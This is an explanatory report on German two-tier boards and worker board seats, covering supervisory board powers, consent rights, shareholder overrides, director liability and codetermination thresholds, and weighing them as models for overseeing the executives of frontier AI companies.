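# Two-tier boards and worker board seats as models for overseeing frontier AI companies

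## What are two-tier boards and codetermination, and why consider them for AI companies?

In a company with a two-tier board, one group runs the business and a separate group, with no members in common, supervises them. Germans call the executives' body the Vorstand, or management board, and the overseers' body the Aufsichtsrat, or supervisory board. Codetermination is the legal right of workers to take part in a company's decisions. In Germany it gives employees up to half the seats on a large company's supervisory board. The two arrangements developed together in German law, but some countries have one without the other. Both are relevant to the newer question of who can check the executives of a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) when keeping its promises to the public would reduce its profit.

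### What a board is for

Thousands of shareholders cannot all run a company, and few of them have much reason to monitor the people who do. Someone with a thousandth of the shares who spends a month going through the accounts does all the work but gets only a thousandth of whatever it saves. The legal scholar Hopt (2016), in *The German Law of and Experience with the Supervisory Board*, says this "rational apathy" is why small shareholders rarely use their rights against managers. So shareholders elect a board to monitor managers for them. In most systems the board hires the top executives, sets their pay and replaces them if they do badly.

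Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty. Care means doing the job diligently, and loyalty means not using the position for private gain at the company's expense. An honest decision that turns out badly is usually not a breach of duty. The business judgment rule, which German courts apply to members of both boards, protects directors who had good reason to think they were acting for the company's benefit and had adequate information when they decided.

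People disagree about what counts as the company's benefit. The dominant American view is shareholder primacy, which holds that managers should serve only the owners. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, point out that this is an academic doctrine that took hold in the 1970s and 1980s and is not written into any US statute. Its supporters argue that workers and lenders can protect themselves with contracts that fix a wage or an interest rate. Shareholders get whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else, and no contract can fix that amount, so on this argument control of the company is their only protection. They also gain most directly when the company grows, which gives them a reason to use that control well. German law takes a broader view. Hopt describes a general understanding that the management board must weigh the interests of workers and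 the public good along with those of shareholders. An American company can move some way in this direction by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests.

Whoever the board is supposed to serve, it has to check managers who know more than it does. Suppose a chief executive knows that a big project is a year late, but the directors know only what the chief executive's staff put in the slides. If the results disappoint, the directors cannot easily tell bad luck from bad management, and the chief executive, who is best placed to explain, is the person they suspect. Economists call this an agency problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot fully observe its actions. In its *Corporate Governance Factbook*, the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes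 a "vertical" agency problem between owners and managers from a "horizontal" one between a controlling shareholder and the small shareholders affected by that shareholder's choices.

### One board or two

Suppose a small company that makes hospital beds has three executives and six outside directors, and its chief executive wants to borrow heavily to build a second factory.

A one-tier board might have three executives and six outside directors. The executives present a plan, and all nine members debate it and vote, including the chief executive who proposed it. The outside directors can outvote the executives. They can also see how the executives respond to questions, such as whether the head of finance hesitates when asked about a loan.

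With a two-tier board, the three executives form the management board and settle the plan among themselves. The six outsiders form the supervisory board, which meets separately and works from a report. If the company's rules require the supervisory board's consent for new factories, the outsiders can refuse, and no executive has a vote. The outsiders can also talk freely about whether the chief executive should stay. But because they aren't at the management board's meeting, they don't see the head of finance hesitate.

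Hopt describes the same trade-off, in which the two-tier board's main strength is that it clearly separates management from control, and the one-tier board's is that every member has easy access to information. Hopt finds neither model clearly superior and sees them becoming more alike. Modern one-tier boards delegate the running of the company to executives and appoint more independent directors, which partly separates management from control within a single board. The OECD reports a similar trend. Among jurisdictions that permit one-tier boards, 76% now require or encourage companies to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair, up from 44% in 2014. Both kinds of board also share a weakness that no board structure removes: managers supply most of the information and usually prepare even the decisions that the board itself takes.

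An AI company whose board already consists mostly of outsiders would therefore gain somewhat less from a second board than one might expect from an organisation chart. Any gain would have to come from the second board's powers and members.

### Worker seats and works councils

Codetermination comes in two forms. In board-level codetermination, workers fill some of the seats on the company's board and so take part in its largest decisions. A member who gets a seat this way is a worker director, and all the members from one side, workers or shareholders, make up that side's bench. In shop-floor codetermination, the staff of a workplace elect a works council, which deals with the employer over employment and working conditions. Jäger and colleagues explain that these councils have the right to be informed and consulted, but only sometimes share in the decision.

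At the bed maker, a works council would negotiate with management over night shifts, but the board would decide how to finance the second factory and who runs the company. If the company grew past 500 employees, German law would reserve a third of the supervisory board's seats for worker directors. Past 2,000, it would reserve half. The chair would then have a tie-breaking vote, and the shareholder side could choose the chair if the two sides disagreed on one. Lawyers call this quasi-parity because both sides have equal numbers of seats but the chair can break ties. An AI developer's works council might likewise bargain over software that monitors staff, while the board would decide on the release of a new model. Proposals to give AI staff a voice in safety decisions therefore mostly concern board seats, as does nearly everything that follows.

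Economists have argued about worker board seats for decades. Jensen and Meckling warned in 1979 that investors would stop funding companies in which workers could vote themselves the proceeds. Defenders replied that sharing control balances power between employers and workers and helps information pass between them. In the studies that Jäger and colleagues review, worker seats had zero or slightly positive effects on pay, investment and productivity, which gives little support to either side. These results count against the fear that worker directors would wreck an AI company's finances, but they leave open whether worker directors would make it safer. The claim about information matters more for safety, since staff tend to notice safety problems before directors do.

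### Where the arrangements came from and where they exist

Until 1870, the founders of a German stock corporation needed the state's permission, and the state supervised the company afterwards. A law passed that year removed the permission requirement, and founders set up more than 900 corporations in the next three years. The supervisory board began as a private substitute for the state's supervision, which is close to the role some people now want boards to play at AI companies. Shareholders chose the board's members, so the overseers now answered to them instead of to the state.

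Workers gained seats on supervisory boards later, through a 1922 law that followed agreements on shared governance between German unions and employers' associations in 1918 and 1919 and a works council law in 1920. McGaughey (2015), in *The codetermination bargains*, argues that such laws codified deals the two sides had already made, and that the deals needed two unusual conditions: employers had temporarily lost some of their bargaining advantage, and the unions had united in seeking a voice in corporate governance. The Nazi government abolished the system and banned the free unions. According to *Co-Determination Law (May 21, 1951)*, an entry in the online collection German History in Documents and Images, some union leaders and Social Democrats blamed business for Hitler's rise and in 1945 demanded the nationalisation of industry. The 1951 law instead gave workers full parity on the boards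 of coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees, with a neutral extra member to settle deadlocks. A 1952 law gave workers a third of the seats in a wider range of companies, and the Codetermination Act of 1976 brought quasi-parity to companies with more than 2,000 employees.

Two-tier boards were the standard structure in only seven of the 52 jurisdictions that the OECD compared at the end of 2024: Austria, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Indonesia, Latvia and Poland. Eighteen let companies choose, among them France, the Netherlands and Denmark. Twenty-four had one-tier boards, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India, while Italy, Japan and Portugal offered several models with an extra audit body. China's 2023 company law required listed companies to replace their supervisory boards with audit committees by January 1, 2026. Companies that can have a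 supervisory board often don't. In Finland, four listed companies have one and 128 do not. Switzerland is a useful example for overseeing a single risky industry, because it lets most companies choose but requires two tiers of banks and insurers.

Worker board seats do not always go with two-tier boards. Eleven European countries and China set a legal minimum for employee representation, from one member up to half the board, and a third is the most common share. Sweden has one-tier boards, yet its employees have a statutory right to appoint two or three members. Estonia has two-tier boards but no general law on worker seats. In Germany the two are harder to separate. Hopt, who would like shareholders to be able to choose the board structure, attributes Germany's refusal to allow this partly to tradition but mainly to the unions, which know that parity or quasi-parity between worker and shareholder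 representatives would be much less acceptable on a one-tier board. The United States has neither two-tier boards nor a general law on worker seats. An American AI company that wanted either would have to write it into its own governing documents, unless a legislature required it first.

### The problem at AI companies

Imagine a company whose stated mission is to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit. Its executives decide when to train a larger model and when to release it. Training takes enormous computing power, so they need investors, who are more willing to pay when the company is ahead of its rivals or close behind. Late in testing, staff find that the new model will sometimes help a user do something dangerous, and that a proper fix would take four months.

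The executives would lose revenue by waiting those four months and might find it harder to raise money. If they release the model and it does harm, people outside the company will suffer most of it. The mission may require them to wait, and may also require them to turn down money that comes with an expectation of speed. They may decide otherwise because they sincerely believe that a careful company does more good at the front of the field than behind it, but that belief also favors the choice that brings in more revenue.

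Ordinary corporate governance does not deal with this well because it was designed mainly for the OECD's vertical problem, in which managers stray from what the owners want. Here managers and owners may agree completely, and the public, which has the most to lose, has no seat. The usual case for shareholder control depends on everyone else being able to get protection by contract, but a stranger whom a model harms never had a contract with its developer. The situation calls for mission oversight, in which somebody checks that the company keeps to its stated public purpose when this conflicts with profit, and can act if it does not.

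A supervisory board is worth considering because it takes the decision to dismiss executives, and potentially some business decisions, out of the executives' hands. Worker seats are worth considering because the people who train and test models may know about a defect long before an outside director does, and because a director elected by staff does not owe the seat to investors. But German law gave workers seats to defend workers' interests, and AI company staff may own shares in their employer, in which case delaying a release costs them money too. Neither arrangement automatically includes a representative of the public.

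Whether any of these bodies could oversee a frontier AI company depends on three things, and a body can have one without the other two.

Overseers' power depends on whether they can make decisions that managers cannot reverse, such as dismissing the chief executive or refusing a training run before it starts, and on whether anyone else can overrule them. These powers vary among two-tier boards. A German supervisory board appoints the managers, whereas in Indonesia the shareholders elect them, and the supervisory board can neither appoint nor permanently remove them.

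Overseers who could refuse a release also need to hear about a failed test while they can still refuse, and they need enough expertise to understand what it means. It matters a great deal whether they can hear about it from someone other than the executives who want the release.

The last test is whose interests the overseers serve. This depends partly on their formal independence, but also on who chose them, who pays them, who can remove them, and what they personally lose by saying no. Overseers are captured when they come to serve the managers they oversee or their own private interests. This can happen as easily to a worker director who wants to keep a good relationship with management as to an outside director who holds stock.

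## What can a German supervisory board do, and what may it not do?

A German supervisory board appoints the people who run the company and can veto some of their decisions. It cannot run the company itself, and shareholders can overrule its vetoes. Most of the rules are in the Stock Corporation Act (Aktiengesetz, or AktG), which is available in an official English translation on the legal database juris. By contrast, Delaware law, which governs most large American companies and both OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a single board nearly all the powers that Germany divides between two.

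### Who runs the company

Under § 76 of the Act, the management board manages the company "on its own responsibility", so in an independent company nobody can give it orders. Shareholders may vote on a management question only if the management board asks them to (§ 119), and § 111 forbids handing management tasks to the supervisory board. If the hospital-bed maker's supervisory board thinks the company should redesign a bed with a weak side rail, its members can ask questions, argue, and remind the managers that the supervisory board decides whether to reappoint them, but they cannot order a redesign.

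Unlike a German supervisory board, a Delaware board can take a decision back from executives whenever it likes. Delaware's statute makes the board responsible for managing the business or for directing those who do, so executives have only the authority that the directors leave them.

The only exception to the ban on sitting on both German boards (§ 105) is that a supervisory board member may fill in for up to a year if a manager falls ill or leaves suddenly, but may not do any supervising during that time. A former manager of a listed company must wait two years before joining its supervisory board, unless holders of more than a quarter of the votes nominate them. Delaware has no such rules, and a chief executive there can chair the board that judges their own work.

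### Appointing and dismissing managers

The supervisory board appoints managers for up to five years at a time (§ 84). It can reappoint them, but only by a new vote in the last year of the term. It also sets their pay, and should normally cut it if the company's position worsens so much that full pay would be unfair to the company. A committee can prepare these decisions, but the full board must vote on them. Shareholders cannot take over the choice of managers, even through the company's by-laws (Frankfurt School, *Corporate Governance in Germany*, 2025).

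The supervisory board needs good cause to dismiss a manager early. The Act gives three examples: gross breach of duty, inability to manage the company properly, and a vote of no confidence by the general meeting, unless shareholders withdrew their confidence for plainly irrelevant reasons. Other causes can qualify, but a board that only dislikes the chief executive's strategy would have a weak case for dismissal. It can instead let the term run out or pay the chief executive to leave.

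A dismissed manager cannot keep the job by going to court, because the dismissal stands until a court issues a final ruling against it. The company may still have to pay the manager if the employment contract has not ended.

In Delaware the board can remove a chief executive at any time, with or without cause, and only the severance terms depend on the contract. A German supervisory board would have less freedom in a dispute over safety. If it thought its chief executive was putting sales ahead of a public promise, but shareholders were happy with the sales, it could not count on them to pass a vote of no confidence. It would then have to show a breach of duty, incompetence or something comparably serious. The same rule would protect a cautious chief executive from a supervisory board that wanted to go faster.

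### The consent list

Consent rights bring the supervisory board closest to managing the company. FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), lecture slides from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, lists management as one of the board's four possible tasks, alongside monitoring, personnel decisions and work on the annual accounts.

Under § 111, either the by-laws or the supervisory board must list types of transactions that managers may carry out only with the supervisory board's consent. The Act leaves the contents open, so the list can be long or nearly empty. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) reports that companies often set an amount above which an investment needs approval. It also cites anecdotal evidence that supervisory board votes are often unanimous. This could be because managers drop or change plans the board would reject, or because the board seldom objects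 to anything.

The supervisory board can add to the list of transactions that need its consent by its own resolution, without asking shareholders. A majority worried about a coming decision could therefore make it subject to the board's consent, if it heard about the decision early enough. At an AI developer, the Stock Corporation Act's phrase "types of business transactions" would cover a large contract for computing power more obviously than the release of a model, so a careful board would list model releases explicitly.

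A Delaware board needs no list, because it can reserve any decision for itself.

### A refused acquisition, step by step

Suppose the bed maker has grown and listed its shares, and its by-laws require the supervisory board's consent for any acquisition above €50 million. The managers want to buy a maker of operating tables for €400 million.

The managers negotiate the price themselves, then have to report the plan to the supervisory board, if possible early enough for it to give its view before they sign. The supervisory board worries about the debt and hires a valuer, who thinks the target is worth €300 million. The board refuses consent by seven votes to five. It cannot negotiate a lower price or tell the managers to bid for a different company.

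If the supervisory board refuses a deal, the managers can drop it, come back with better terms, or ask the shareholders to overrule the refusal. For a shareholder vote, the company must call the general meeting at least 30 days ahead, and the seller may not wait that long. Both boards must also publish a recommendation on the proposal, so everyone, including the seller, can see that they disagree. Managers who expect to need the supervisory board's goodwill when their terms end have good reason to avoid such a public disagreement.

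To override the refusal, the managers need at least three quarters of the votes cast by shareholders. If the company has 100 million shares and the holders of 60 million vote, the managers need 45 million votes. Just over 15 million votes against, or about 15% of all the shares, are enough to uphold the refusal. An override is therefore hard to win when ownership is spread out, but a parent company or founder with three quarters of the votes can pass one alone. Workers can't vote unless they own shares, so an override also bypasses any worker directors who voted no.

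If the shareholders side with the managers, the managers may buy the company. They may also have more protection from personal liability, because under § 93 managers do not owe the company damages for acts based on a lawful shareholder resolution. The supervisory board's approval would not have given them that protection. The board members who voted no stay in office and can decline to reappoint the chief executive later, but being overruled does not give them good cause for dismissal now.

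If the chief executive had instead signed the contract without asking, it would normally still bind the company, because under § 82 nobody can restrict the management board's power to represent the company to outsiders. The consent requirement binds the managers only internally. Ignoring it would be a serious breach of duty, for which the supervisory board could dismiss them and seek damages. The threat of these penalties strongly deters most managers, but the board can impose them only after the breach. A company can sometimes resell a bad acquisition, but an AI developer cannot get back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them.

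The override is the largest limit on the supervisory board's power to protect the public. If the board refused a release on safety grounds, investors could still approve it with a three-quarters majority. The Act forbids a German company to raise that majority or add other conditions in its by-laws, but a company elsewhere that copied this arrangement in its own governing documents could leave the override out.

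Delaware shareholders cannot directly overrule a board that turns down an acquisition. They can replace the directors instead, usually by a simple majority and without giving a reason, although this is harder when directors serve staggered terms. A German supervisory board is easier to overrule on a single decision, but its members are harder to remove. Removing a member whom shareholders elected normally takes three quarters of the votes cast, and shareholders cannot remove worker directors this way.

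### Inspecting the books and suing managers

Besides receiving regular reports from the managers, the supervisory board may inspect the company's records and assets, including its cash and inventory. It can assign the inspection to one of its members or hire an expert, and it engages the outside auditor to check the annual accounts. The right to inspect belongs to the board as a body, so a member who suspects a problem must first persuade colleagues. In Delaware, by contrast, a single director can demand to see the books for any purpose reasonably related to the director's job.

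If monitoring turns up misconduct, the supervisory board represents the company in any claim against the managers (§ 112), since they are unlikely to sue themselves. The board has little freedom not to pursue such a claim. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, settled this in 1997 in ARAG/Garmenbeck. ARAG, a legal-expenses insurer, and its subsidiaries had done business with a letterbox company that borrowed at unusually high interest rates, lent at unusually low ones, and covered its losses with new business until it collapsed in 1990. Members of ARAG's supervisory board put the damage at more than 80 million Deutschmarks and wanted to sue the chief executive. The board voted twice against doing so, and the dissenting members asked the courts to declare those votes void.

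The court sent the case back to a lower court and explained how a supervisory board must decide whether to sue a manager. The board must first assess whether the manager breached a duty, how likely a lawsuit is to succeed, and whether the company could collect the money. Judges can fully review this assessment. If the claim looks promising, the board must normally pursue it. It may decline only if the company's own interests weigh at least as heavily against suing, for example because a trial would badly damage its reputation. Sympathy for a deserving colleague is rarely enough. If a manager has merely had poor results without breaching a duty, the board may look for a replacement but cannot claim damages.

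Delaware directors have more discretion and can usually treat the choice to sue an executive like any other business decision. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if they show that the directors could not judge the matter impartially.

Settling is also harder in Germany. According to Nase and Neumann (2026) in *Corporate Governance 2026*, the company can waive or settle its claims only after three years, and only if the general meeting agrees and holders of 10% of the share capital do not object. Even a very large majority may not be enough, as Volkswagen's settlements after its diesel emissions scandal show. Two former managers agreed to pay €11.2 million and €4.1 million, and insurers about €270 million, according to Mondaq's *VW must learn its lesson*. In return, Volkswagen waived possible claims against all other current and former members of both boards. More than 99% of the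 votes at the 2021 general meeting favored the agreements, but investor associations sued, and the Federal Court of Justice struck down the approval of the insurance settlement.

### What members risk themselves

Supervisory board members owe the company the same kind of care as managers do and must pay for losses they cause by neglecting it (§§ 93 and 116). In a dispute, the burden is on them to prove that they were careful. Their duty to sue managers adds to the risk. A September 2018 ruling confirmed ARAG/Garmenbeck and, according to JD Supra's *Aufsichtsräte be aware!*, tightened members' liability. Mayer Brown's *On the supervisory board's obligation concerning the claim tracking* (2019) explains that, under the ruling, members who fail to pursue a claim become liable themselves, and the time limit for suing them starts only when the time limit for suing the manager has run out. In a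 listed company each limit is ten years, so a member could face a claim for inaction almost twenty years after the original misconduct.

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil II ZR 78/24* (2025) concerned a much smaller company. Its by-laws limited it to insurance business, but in 2015 its manager began buying land at foreclosure auctions and reselling it. A customer bought two properties that the company could not deliver, won a judgment against it, and recovered only part of the money. The customer then took over the company's claims against the chair of its supervisory board and sued for about €143,000.

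Since late 2012, the chair's only monitoring had been to ask the manager whether everything was all right when they met by chance in the street or at the local bakery. The manager always said yes. A lower court agreed that this was a breach of duty but thought it made no difference, because a check of the accounts at the end of 2015 would have come too late to stop the sales. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the chair should have insisted on quarterly reports even while the company appeared dormant, and that a proper report would have revealed the land deals by August 2015, before either sale. It sent the case back for a new decision.

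Delaware law is more lenient, letting a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Hopt (2019), in *Der Aufsichtsrat*, treats wider duties and stricter civil and criminal liability as a downside of the German board's growing importance. Insurance can reduce what board members personally pay in civil damages. German managers with company-paid insurance must bear part of any loss themselves, but the Act exempts supervisory board members from this rule.

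Liability of this kind encourages members to inform themselves carefully, but it covers the company's losses. A member who ignores a danger to people outside the company may owe the company damages if it ends up paying fines or compensation. If those people bear all the harm, the company may have no loss to claim.

### Oversight a few days a year

Supervisory board members usually have other jobs. The Act allows one person to sit on up to ten supervisory boards, with a chair's seat counting double, and a parent company's executives can hold up to five more seats within their own group. The board must meet twice every half-year, though an unlisted company's board may decide to meet only once. *Supervisory board work* (2024), a survey by the executive-search firm Spencer Stuart, found that the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, held an average of seven meetings in 2023, with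 a range from four to ten. Only 15 of the 40 held separate strategy meetings.

Seven meetings a year are about seven weeks apart. The average board had 15 members in 2022, according to Spencer Stuart (2024). If 15 people attend a six-hour meeting, each could speak for 24 minutes, and less once the managers have presented. Members also spend time on committees and reading, but the managers work on the company's business every day.

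Any member of the supervisory board can demand an extra meeting, which must take place within two weeks of being called, and can call it personally if the chair does nothing. Between meetings, the board can also vote in writing or by phone if no member objects. These rules help only a member who already knows that something is wrong. A consent right works better for part-time overseers because the managers have to come to them and wait for an answer. It would suit a decision to start a large training run, which a company plans well ahead. It would work much less well for frequent small changes to a model already in use, because the overseers would either hold up routine work or approve it without looking closely.

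They would also need to understand what they were approving. Spencer Stuart (2026) found that only about 6% of DAX 40 supervisory board members have worked in the technology sector. The Act requires the boards of listed companies, banks and insurers to be collectively familiar with their company's industry. An AI developer's board would need more expertise than that to judge a safety test, and its members might need to work nearly full-time.

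## How do workers get seats, and how much power do the seats carry?

A German company's size and industry determine how many supervisory board seats its workers get. Outside coal and steel, shareholder directors can outvote worker directors by voting together, so worker directors can block a decision only if a shareholder director joins them or abstains.

| | One-third rule | Quasi-parity | Coal and steel |
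|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | More than 500 | More than 2,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Board size | Not fixed | 12, 16 or 20 | 11, 15 or 21 |
| Worker bench | A third of the board | 6, 8 or 10 | 5, 7 or 10 |
| Union nominees on that bench | No reserved seats | 2, 2 or 3 | 3, 4 or 6 |
| Who settles a tie between benches | No tie can arise | The chair | A neutral member |

### A third of the seats

The one-third rule comes from the *Gesetz über die Drittelbeteiligung der Arbeitnehmer im Aufsichtsrat* (2004), or One-Third Participation Act. It covers companies with more than 500 employees and some smaller, non-family stock corporations that registered before August 10, 1994. The whole workforce directly elects the worker directors by secret ballot and majority vote.

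Three worker directors on a board of nine can lose every vote six to three, but they still receive the same reports as the other directors. The German parliament's research service explains in *Grundzüge der Unternehmensmitbestimmung in Deutschland* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) that worker directors have the same rights and duties as the shareholders' representatives. They must keep the board's secrets, and the staff who elected them cannot tell them how to vote.

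### Half the seats

The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) gives workers half the board seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees. The board has 12 members in a company with up to 10,000 employees, 16 with up to 20,000, and 20 above that. A smaller company's by-laws may set one of the larger sizes instead.

On a board of 20, the Act gives three of the ten worker seats to union representatives and seven to employees of the company. One of those seven must come from the managerial staff, the senior employees just below the management board. That member's career depends heavily on the executives the board oversees, so the ten worker representatives may not be fully united. The other employee seats mostly go to works council members, according to *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* (2026), a press release from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the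 research foundation of the German union confederation.

Companies with up to 8,000 employees normally hold direct elections. In larger ones, staff at each site elect delegates, who then choose the worker directors. The workforce can vote to switch methods. Each site gets one delegate for every 90 eligible voters, but if that gives it more than 25, the Act halves the number and gives each delegate two votes. A plant with 3,600 eligible voters therefore sends 20 delegates instead of 40.

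Groups of employees nominate lists of candidates for the ordinary employee seats, and 100 signatures are enough for a list. Candidates must be at least 18 and have worked for the company for a year. Managerial staff nominate candidates for their seat, and unions with members in the company nominate candidates for theirs, but the delegates or the whole workforce make the final choice in both cases. Competing lists win seats in proportion to their votes, so a minority of the staff can win a seat. Under such rules, a group of employees at an AI company who were worried about safety could run their own list.

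An employee who leaves the company also loses the board seat. The Act forbids employers to punish worker directors for their board work, including by holding back their careers, but an employee who criticises management in a meeting still has to work for that management afterwards. Union officials don't have this problem because the company doesn't employ them, but they know less about what goes on inside it.

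The German Act exempts companies whose aims are directly and essentially political, charitable, educational, scientific or artistic, along with publishers of news and opinion. The exemption therefore covers many of the organisations that most resemble a company with a public mission. A nonprofit AI laboratory might qualify as scientific, but a company that sells its models would find that harder to argue.

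### How the chair settles a 10 to 10 vote

Suppose the hospital-bed maker now employs 21,000 people in Germany and has a supervisory board of 20. Its managers want to close a plant, which requires the board's consent. All ten shareholder representatives vote in favor and all ten worker directors vote against. A motion needs a majority of the votes cast, so it fails at 10 to 10.

The board then votes again on the same motion. If the vote ties again, the chair gets a casting vote, and the closure passes 11 to 10. The vice-chair never gets a casting vote, even when standing in for the chair.

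This makes the choice of chair very important. In the first round, a candidate needs two thirds of all the votes, or 14 on a board of 20, which requires support from both benches. If nobody reaches 14, the shareholder bench elects the chair alone and the worker bench elects the vice-chair. Shareholders can therefore always secure the casting vote by withholding their votes in the first round.

But the casting vote only breaks ties. If one shareholder representative abstains on the plant closure, it fails 10 to 9, and if one votes against it, it fails 11 to 9. If the managerial member of the worker bench votes for the closure, it passes 11 to 9 in the first round. Under these rules, ten worker directors at an AI company could delay a model release with one abstention from the other side, provided that all ten agreed and shareholders did not override them.

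Worker directors have no say in some decisions about subsidiaries. If their company owns at least a quarter of another company that also has worker directors, only the shareholder representatives on their board decide how to use those shares when the other company appoints its board, sells its assets or dissolves. An AI developer that put its research in one company and its products in another could use a rule like this to exclude the parent's worker directors from important decisions about the subsidiary.

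### Appointing a manager against the workers' wishes

The board follows a slower procedure for appointing managers. Suppose the shareholder bench wants a chief executive whom the worker bench opposes.

1. The candidate needs two thirds of the members' votes, which is 14 out of 20. The vote is 10 to 10, so the appointment fails.
2. A committee of four, made up of the chair, the vice-chair and one more member from each bench, has a month to propose someone. Members may still propose other candidates. The board votes again, and this time a candidate needs a majority of all members, or 11 votes. The shareholders' candidate gets 10 and fails again.
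3. The board votes a third time. The chair now has a casting vote, and the candidate wins with 11.

The worker bench can therefore delay an appointment for up to about a month, but it cannot stop a united shareholder bench. The delay gives both sides time to look for a compromise candidate. The shareholder bench must also decide whether it wants a chief executive whom half the board has voted against twice.

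The board dismisses managers by the same steps, but it must also have good cause. If the ten worker directors wanted to remove a chief executive who had hidden a failed safety test, they would need four shareholder representatives to vote with them in the first vote but only one in the second.

### Coal and steel

The coal and steel rules are older and give workers more power. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951; English text from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection) sets the standard board at 11 members: five from each side and one neutral member who breaks ties. Companies with more capital may have 15 or 21 members.

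One of the five members on each side must also be an outsider. These two outsiders and the neutral member may not work for the company, have a significant economic interest in it, or represent a union or employers' association. They also may not have represented one in the year before the election. Unions nominate three of the five candidates for the worker bench. The works councils elect the candidates, and the shareholders' meeting must accept their choices.

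The other ten board members propose the neutral member by a majority that includes at least three members from each bench, and the shareholders' meeting then votes on the candidate. If the benches cannot agree, or the shareholders reject their candidate, each bench picks two people for a conciliation committee, which suggests three names within a month. The shareholders can refuse all three only for important reasons, and a court can review the refusal. If the court upholds it, the committee suggests three more. The shareholders can choose freely only if the court upholds a second refusal or the committee makes no suggestion.

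The neutral member is hard to remove once in office. At least three board members must ask a court to do it and have good cause.

The neutral member of a German supervisory board comes closer than any other member to being an independent overseer with real power. But this member is neutral only between shareholders and workers. Those two sides choose the neutral member, and both may prefer to keep a steelworks running even if it pollutes a nearby town. An AI company that wanted someone to represent the public would need to choose that person differently.

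The Act also gives workers influence over the management board. Every company it covers must have a labour director, a full member of the management board who is usually responsible for personnel. The supervisory board cannot appoint or dismiss the labour director if a majority of the worker bench votes against it. On a board of 11, three worker-side members can block either decision. Companies under the 1976 Act must also have a labour director, but their worker bench has no such veto. A similar rule could protect an AI company's head of safety from being dismissed by a shareholder bench that found them too cautious.

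### The Constitutional Court's 1979 ruling

The employers' confederation warned that the 1976 Act would restrict the freedom of business, while the union confederation opposed it because the chair's second vote lets shareholders win a tie (Göres 2026, *50 Jahre Mitbestimmungsgesetz*). Companies, employers' associations and a shareholders' group challenged the Act in the Federal Constitutional Court.

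The challengers argued that the Act took away part of the shareholders' property and put unions inside companies whose employers' associations had to bargain against those unions. The court rejected both arguments on March 1, 1979. It noted that the Act did not impose full parity, because shareholders could secure the chair and the casting vote, which gave them a slight advantage. It also held that lawmakers may regulate shares in a large company more heavily than a house, because owning shares is less personal and affects many other people. Finally, it found that worker directors did not have enough influence to make employers' associations dependent on unions.

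The casting vote that unions had objected to thus helped the law survive the court challenge. The court did not decide whether lawmakers could require full parity in every industry.

### Worker seats in the Netherlands, Sweden and France

Other countries give workers fewer seats but often start at a lower headcount. They also differ in whom they allow to fill the seats.

In the Netherlands, a special regime applies to companies that, for three years, have had a works council, at least €16 million in equity and at least 100 employees in the country. The works council can recommend candidates for a third of the supervisory board. The board must nominate them unless it considers them unsuitable, in which case a court can settle the dispute. Shareholders then vote on the nominees. Candidates may not work for the company or be union officials who bargain with it. These members therefore have no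 job at the company to lose, but they also lack an employee's everyday contact with colleagues. Companies with a one-tier board can apply the same rules to their non-executive directors.

Swedish workers can have two seats on the board of a company with at least 25 employees, and three if it has at least 1,000 and operates in several industries. Local unions that have a collective agreement with the company choose who fills these seats, usually from among its employees. These board members have full voting rights but must stay out of discussions about collective bargaining and strikes.

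French law requires worker directors in companies with at least 1,000 permanent employees in France, or 5,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. A board with up to eight other members must have at least one worker director, and a larger board at least two. The rule applies to one-tier and two-tier boards. French worker directors must give up any union or works council post, whereas many German worker directors also hold such a post.

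In Sweden, and in French companies with one-tier boards, worker directors meet with the chief executive, but there are only one to three of them, so they rarely decide a vote. To block an AI model release, workers would need far more seats than either country requires.

### Staying below the threshold

Only employees in Germany count towards the German thresholds, and only they can vote or stand for the worker seats. Konrad Erzberger, a shareholder in the travel company TUI, argued that this broke European Union law. Most of TUI's workers in the EU were outside Germany. Employees in Germany who moved to a TUI subsidiary abroad would lose their vote and any board seat they held, which Erzberger said would discourage them from moving.

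The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in 2017, holding that employees who had always worked abroad had no claim under the rules on free movement. Those rules also do not guarantee that people who move keep the rights they had at home, so Germany could limit its system to its own territory. A company can therefore employ tens of thousands of people abroad without reaching a German threshold, which would matter for an AI developer with only a small German office.

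Groups of companies can also avoid the one-third rule, because a parent normally counts a subsidiary's employees only if it has a formal control agreement with the subsidiary or has fully integrated it. A parent with five subsidiaries of 300 employees each may therefore have no worker directors. Sick (2024), in *Erosion der Unternehmensmitbestimmung*, estimates that closing the gaps in the one-third rule could bring up to 1,500 more companies under it, and that another 800 or more break the law.

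### Freezing the board as a European company

The best-known way around the rules is to become a European company, or SE (Societas Europaea), a legal form that EU law created for businesses working across borders. Suppose the bed maker converts when it has 480 employees and no worker directors. Its managers must negotiate over board seats with a body representing the employees. If they cannot agree, the fallback rules preserve the rights to board seats that workers had before the conversion, and here they had none. The company can then grow to 5,000 employees without having to give workers any board seats, because the German laws apply only to the legal forms they list, and the SE is not one of them.

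A company that converts to an SE with 1,900 employees and a third of its board seats held by workers can keep that share after passing 2,000 employees. A company that already has parity normally cannot use a conversion to end it. The SE is therefore most useful to a company that grows fast and converts early, as a successful AI start-up could. Other companies combine a German partnership with a foreign legal form that the 1976 Act doesn't mention.

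The latest figures come from I.M.U., an institute of the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, which campaigns for stricter rules. *Bericht* (2026), an October story by the news agency dts, reports that just under 57% of the large companies that the 1976 Act would normally cover had parity boards in 2025, down from about 60% in 2022 and more than 67% in 2019. The institute says about 500 large companies withhold parity from at least 3.18 million employees, about 700,000 more employees than in 2022.

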